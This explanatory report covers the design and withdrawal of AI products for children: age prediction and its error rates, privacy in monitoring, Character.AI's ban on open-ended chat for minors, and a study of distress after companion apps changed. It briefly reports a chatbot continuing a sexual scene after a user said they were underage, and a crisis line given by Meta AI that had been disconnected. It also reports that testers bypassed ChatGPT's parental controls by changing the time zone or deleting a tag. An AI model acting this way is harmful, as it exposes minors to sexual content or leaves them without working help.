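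KORA found that Meta AI had given a teenager with anorexia the number of a crisis line that had been disconnected since 2023. Someone at the helper's developer should call every number in the prepared replies once a month.

All of this monitoring reduces the privacy of children, most of whom did nothing unusual. A child who learns that adults read her messages may stop writing honestly, and she may be the one who most needs to tell someone. But if the helper hides the monitoring, she could tell it something she believed was private. The helper should explain in one plain sentence that a trained adult may read a message if someone seems to be in danger.

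The developer can reduce the privacy risk by deleting ordinary sessions after perhaps 30 days, keeping flagged ones separately and recording who opens them. Removing names gives limited protection, because a story that mentions a stepfather, a school and a pet's name could still identify a child. KORA's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* asks AI companies to share anonymised usage data, which raises the same problem. Researchers badly need this data to make their simulated children more realistic, but companies could start by sharing counts of the subjects children raise and how often each safeguard is triggered.

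The developer also has to decide in advance when to switch a feature off. A single harmful reply should be enough to stop the model from writing feedback until someone has found the cause. The helper can keep working meanwhile, because every exercise has a stored comment it can show instead.

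## Giving the product to the right people and managing the change

A limited product protects only the children who use it, and many of the reading and mathematics helper's intended users will already have tried a broader product. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds have used an AI chatbot. They most often mention ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13. A company that runs both a limited and a full version has to decide who gets each one. If it takes a function away from people who already rely on it, it also has to manage the change.

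### Sorting users by age

Asking for a birth date is easy, but a child who wants the adult version can type an earlier year. When the institute's testers opened ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI never asked them to prove the ages they gave.

OpenAI asks users their age and also estimates it (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*). Its age prediction considers how long an account has existed, when and how the person uses it, what they generally talk about and what age they stated. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the company defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age or lacks information. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that predictions can change, so a person who has used the adult version for months may get an email saying the account is now in teen mode.

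An adult can leave teen mode by passing an identity check. Persona, an outside company, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. It deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Age estimates from faces are presumably least reliable for people close to 18, who are most likely to need the check.

Parents already know their child's age, but many don't understand or use the settings, as Torney and Radesky say of parental controls on social media. *Understanding Parents' Desires*, the interview study with 24 parents, cites a survey in which 64% of parents did not know that their teenager had used generative AI. Children also get around settings. The institute's testers bypassed ChatGPT's Quiet Hours by changing the device's time zone, and a parent's Study Hours by deleting a tag from the start of a message.

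If the helper is a separate app or device, its developer doesn't need to predict anyone's age, because everyone who opens it gets the same limits. A parent or teacher installs it and enters the child's school year. A school can also block other chatbots on its own tablets. At home, though, the child can still open a general chatbot on a sibling's phone, and no setting in the helper can prevent that.

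### How prediction errors add up

Suppose 1,000 people use a general chatbot and 100 of them are minors. An age predictor that correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults misses 10 minors and restricts 45 adults. A third of the 135 people it restricts are adults, even though it is wrong about only 5% of adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

Defaulting to the teen version when a user's age is uncertain restricts people on weaker evidence, so more minors get the teen version, but so do more adults. The table compares three predictors on the same 1,000 people. The rates for the Reddit classifier come from *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), which used a language model to find posts that teenagers had probably written.

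| Predictor | Minors missed, of 100 | Adults restricted, of 900 | Adults as a share of everyone restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of minors, flags 5% of adults (assumed) | 10 | 45 | 33% |
| Restricts anyone it is unsure about: catches 98%, flags 20% (assumed) | 2 | 180 | 65% |
| Reddit classifier: catches 74%, flags about 1.6% | 26 | 14 | 16% |

In the researchers' test, only about 5% of the posts that the Reddit classifier flagged were mistakes. The figure is 16% here because minors make up a tenth of the users, while teenagers apparently wrote about three in ten of the test posts. A developer who reads that a predictor is "95% precise" therefore needs to know who was in the test. The 5% figure is also approximate, because nobody had checked the posters' real ages.

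A company is much more likely to hear from adults wrongly placed in teen mode than from minors wrongly treated as adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) reports that many of these adults resent having to hand over more personal details to correct the error. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult has the version he wanted and no reason to report it. If the company adjusts its age predictor in response to complaints, it will tend to miss more minors.

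Checking everyone's identity would catch more minors but reduce privacy. In the example, 900 adults would have to show their face or a document for the company to find 100 minors. If the company checked only the people flagged by the first predictor, it would ask 45 adults and 90 minors, and miss 10 minors. The better choice depends on what the full version contains. Missing 10 minors matters much more if it offers erotic role-play than if it offers slightly blunter answers about history.

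### Error rates in practice

OpenAI describes its signals but publishes no error rates. The best available figure is second-hand, from The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million under-age users a week, that would be about 12 million minors. The 12% miss rate is close to the 10% in the example, but the report gives no matching figure for adults wrongly restricted, and OpenAI may have changed the system since.

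The Youth AI Safety Institute got a worse result in 2026. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds', then wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, about subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and needing a parent to drive them. Some messages said outright that the user was 13 and in middle school. No account moved to teen mode. The chatbot sometimes stated the user's age correctly in its replies, which could lead a parent to think the teen protections were on.

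Seven days may be too short for a system that relies partly on patterns over time, and a handful of accounts can't establish a miss rate. But the result is hard to reconcile with a policy of defaulting to the safer version when in doubt, because a stated age of 19 and a message saying "I'm 13" should create plenty of doubt. The model that wrote the replies had evidently detected the younger age, so OpenAI seems not to have let that information change the account. A developer could add a simple rule to apply the limits as soon as a user claims to be a minor and keep them until the user shows otherwise. A few adults would trigger the rule by joking or quoting their children, but they could correct the mistake.

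### Character.AI withdraws open-ended chat

Age assignment matters most when a company removes something that young people already use. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that until then the company limited minors to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. The company also launched an age-assurance system and promised other ways to use the characters, including what became Stories.

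The company was facing several lawsuits and said it was responding at least partly to questions from regulators. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing it, called the decision a "good first step". She objected that the company hadn't explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy in the process, and hadn't dealt with the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent. She also pointed out that adults would still have the features behind that dependence.

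Nobody seems to have published figures on how many under-18s passed as adults, moved to another companion or stopped. The evidence is better on how people try to keep a companion after losing access. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, one user copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. Another said that a character rebuilt on a different service wouldn't feel like the same companion. A third used an AI coding tool to build a replacement platform because they found waiting for access to return intolerable. These posts concern various losses of access, including outages, so they can't show what most of Character.AI's minors did.

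Users behaved similarly after Soulmate, a companion app, closed. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews and written accounts from earlier research, including responses from 58 Soulmate users, who often tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. If Character.AI's teenagers did the same, some probably ended up on services with weaker protections. If enough did, the ban could have increased the total risk, as in the earlier example of 100 children.

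### Thirty disruptions to AI companions

Do and colleagues studied many such changes. They started with 79 companion and chat apps that each had at least a million downloads, and searched for occasions when a company had altered or ended users' relationships with an AI. They also searched for services that had already closed. They found 30 events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of them, so attempts to protect users are a common cause of disruption.

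The researchers rated each event as high or low on four risk factors, using only facts a company could have known when it made the change. They then measured how people wrote on Reddit around 19 of the events, using 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 communities devoted to the platforms. The data covered the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after. Automated classifiers estimated the daily share of messages that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a word list measured the emotional tone of language linked to grief.

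In simplified form, the statistical model is

*y*_t = α + β*t* + λ*x*_t + *D*_t(θ + ψ*t*)

Here *y*_t is the level of, for example, anxious language on day *t*, with day 0 as the day of the change. The terms α and β describe the level and trend before the change. The term *x*_t is the same measure in three comparison communities, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, and including it helps to remove the effect of outside events. *D*_t is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, so θ is the immediate jump and ψ is the change in the daily trend. The model estimates these for all the events together, so the estimates for each event also draw on data from events with similar risk ratings.

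For an event with average risk ratings, the odds that a message expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. These changes are modest, since if 20 messages in 1,000 had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 22 would afterwards. The estimates are also uncertain, and the 95% interval for suicidal thoughts runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The researchers reported effects whose intervals include zero because their method controlled the share of findings likely to point in the wrong direction.

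The differences between events were larger. The last column of this table compares events rated high on each factor with those rated low, allowing for the other three factors.

| Risk factor | An event rates high if | Rated high, of 30 | Difference after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | It removes or greatly restricts something that supported the relationship | 22 | Odds of suicidal expression 46% higher, loneliness 35% higher |
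| Population vulnerability | It directly affects people at particular risk through age, health or development | 9 | No clear difference |
| Communication deficit | The company didn't adequately explain the change beforehand | 20 | None at first, then the odds of depressed language grow by an extra 1.4% a day |
| Transition-support deficit | The company offers no concrete help, such as export of conversations | 22 | Odds of loneliness 49% higher, depression 8% higher |

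Some of these effects faded quickly. The extra loneliness after events without support shrank by nearly 4% a day, and at that rate it would have disappeared in about ten days. Users may have adjusted, or the loneliest may have stopped posting.

### What Reddit communities can't show

Do and colleagues report no separate estimate for Character.AI's withdrawal. They rated under-18s there as highly vulnerable, but their main result on vulnerability doesn't mean that children coped as well as adults. Few of the 30 events affected a specifically vulnerable group, and the analysis included only 19 events. Adults and minors also post in the same communities, so posts from adults who had lost nothing could hide a strong reaction among teenagers.

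A community's average can rise even if nobody in it feels worse, because people who rarely post may arrive to complain and contented users may stay away. A classifier may also count a message about someone else's suicide as suicidal expression. The researchers therefore describe their results as changes in how communities express themselves rather than changes in individuals' mental health.

The study probably makes disruption look worse than it usually is, because it included only events where users lost their companion completely or where there was a documented negative reaction. The model also gives each event a single date, which doesn't fit a withdrawal like Character.AI's, with an announcement, a shrinking daily limit and a cutoff nearly four weeks later.

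Most importantly for a developer, two weeks of distress can't show whether withdrawing a companion was a mistake. The study had no comparison group of similar teenagers who kept their companion for another year. If some of the teenagers who lost theirs slept better by January or avoided a crisis in March, the data wouldn't include it. The results are therefore better evidence about how to remove a function than about whether to remove it.

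### What teenagers said about restrictions

Namvarpour and colleagues give some idea of what young people object to. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and ended with 17,053 extracts from 3,930 posts that their classifier labelled as relevant to teenagers. They grouped the extracts into 53 topics and paraphrased the posts to make the writers harder to trace.

Some users supported limits, and one recommended sensible restrictions for younger users and a block on sexual material. Others objected that companies treated sex as the only thing minors did with AI companions, although many used them for comfort or creative writing. One user had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were under 18. Posters who accepted stronger protection still thought abrupt, total restrictions were harmful, and wanted time to adjust and an alternative.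 Another user left a platform because it asked for a face check.

The researchers don't say how many posts took each view, and people who post about losing a chatbot are probably those who cared most. The same posts contain good reasons for restrictions. Users described giving up sleep, schoolwork and friends, or having a panic attack when a site went down. One chatbot continued a sexual scene after the user said they were underage. A targeted limit would help with the sexual scene, but probably not with the lost sleep, because that came from the relationship as a whole.

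### Withdrawing a function with less harm

Suppose the helper's developer released an early version with a talking otter, 400 children got used to chatting with it most evenings, and the developer now wants to remove the chat. The developer should tell the children and their parents when and why the chat will end, in words a nine-year-old can read. The otter shouldn't announce the news or say that it will miss anyone, because some children already feel guilty about leaving a chatbot that acts hurt.

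Some evidence supports giving users notice. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI conversation ended, especially if they were strongly attached. Companies have given very different amounts of notice. Soulmate's users had about a week, Character.AI's had nearly four weeks, and Replika's had none before the company removed erotic role-play. No study seems to have compared notice periods, so three or four weeks is a reasonable guess for the otter.

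The developer could reduce the chat in stages, perhaps from 30 minutes a day to 15 and then to three evenings a week. This gives children time to find another routine, but it also prolongs the exposure the developer wants to end and gives determined users time to move elsewhere. If the otter has been doing something dangerous, such as claiming to love children or giving one of them diet advice, the developer should stop that the same day and explain afterwards.

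Children should also be able to keep what they wrote. Inflection, the company behind the chatbot Pi, let users export their conversations when it shifted to business products. After a funding round collapsed, Embodied, which made the Moxie robot for children aged five to ten, helped preserve the robot's basic functions through community-run software. However, a child can paste exported conversations into another chatbot and continue the relationship there. The otter's developer could instead give each child a readable booklet of the stories she made up. A determined child could still copy the text, but the booklet wouldn't provide ready-made instructions for a new otter.

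Human support probably matters most for the few children who took the otter seriously. The developer should have trained staff available in the fortnight after the cutoff, when distress seems to be highest. It should also keep the danger check running on every exercise, because a child who can no longer tell the otter about her evening may write about it in a practice sentence instead. Teachers also need to know the cutoff date so they can look out for children who suddenly seem upset. It is unclear which kinds of support work, because Do and colleagues put exports, refunds, farewell conversations and mental-health resources in one category, and only eight of their 30 events had any of them.

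The developer can repeat its earlier family survey before the cutoff and a month after it to find out where the children go instead. If half of them have moved to a companion app, the developer might offer a supervised writing club or restore a narrower form of storytelling.

Legislation can make gradual change harder. New York's ban on companionship features for minors takes effect on 1 January 2027, so some companies will remove functions during the school holidays, when teenagers see fewer adults outside their families. Those companies can still announce the change beforehand and let users export their data.

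### Who decides for a child

A developer can decide what to sell, and a parent or school can decide whether a nine-year-old uses it, but none of them should have unlimited power over what a child may find out. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which nearly every country except the United States has ratified, gives children rights to information, to privacy and to a say in decisions that affect them. It requires governments to protect them from abuse and exploitation. It also asks adults to take account of a child's growing abilities, so the balance between freedom and protection has to change between the ages of nine and sixteen.

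Information and protection conflict most over subjects that a child can't raise at home. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study tried out different pronouns with a chatbot because it felt less awkward than doing so with a person. A parent who could switch off every mention of gender would take that option away, perhaps deliberately. The helper can leave the subject out because it teaches reading and mathematics. A school that makes the helper its only permitted AI should make sure pupils can get the information elsewhere, such as from the library or a school nurse.

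Privacy similarly limits protection. The parents in the interview study mostly wanted alerts about worrying activity, which require far less reading than a full transcript. The developer should tell a child who can see what. Because some parents may misuse the settings, no parent should be able to turn off the helper's route to a helpline or redirect its alerts about that parent.

*Understanding Parents' Desires* cites research suggesting that relying too heavily on restrictions can hinder children's self-regulation and leave them less prepared for later risks. The institute found no detectable difference between ChatGPT accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, which is hard to defend if this research is right. A developer could instead loosen limits at set ages, let teenagers ask for an earlier change, and give them a reason if the answer is no. When users outgrow the helper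 at about 13, it should hand over their record of skills and tell them what the next product will do differently.

### Adults should usually have the choice

The case for assigning adults to a limited product is much weaker. A company can check someone's age, but no selfie can establish that a person is not in a mental-health crisis. Mistakes would also be more common because there are fewer adults in crisis than children. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 adults are in acute crisis, and a predictor is as good as the one in the first example. It would find nine of them and wrongly restrict about 50 others, so roughly 85% of the people it restricted would not be in crisis. Some of those people might reasonably feel insulted, and others might stop writing honestly to avoid being restricted again.

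A company can respond to what an adult says without moving the person to a different product. ChatGPT, for example, sends some conversations that involve emotional distress to different models. This change can end when the conversation does, but it can still feel like a penalty. Do and colleagues report that some users complained about losing their preferred model in the middle of a conversation.

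Diagnosis is also a poor basis for deciding who should get a limited product. A woman with an intellectual disability may handle a general chatbot well and want help only with its long answers. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, is a useful model. Under the Act, others must presume that an adult can make a decision, help her to make it before concluding that she can't, and accept that an unwise choice doesn't prove incapacity. If they decide for her, they must consider whether a less restrictive option would work. For chatbots, this favours offering her the limited product, explaining in plain words what it leaves out, and letting her try both it and the general one.

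Relatives and care homes may prefer the limited product for their own reasons. It might lead to fewer awkward questions, or save staff from arguing with a resident about something a chatbot said. Whoever sets the limits should therefore record what harm the limits are meant to prevent, and someone with no stake in the outcome should review the limits after a few months.

Dementia is the hardest case because the person's ability to choose will decline. A woman with an early diagnosis could decide in advance which limits she wants and who may switch them on. She might accept a block on purchases as soon as her daughter thinks it necessary, but want to keep the chatbot that talks to her about gardening. By then she may not remember making that choice and may object to the block. Her daughter would have to weigh the earlier instructions against what her mother now says she wants.
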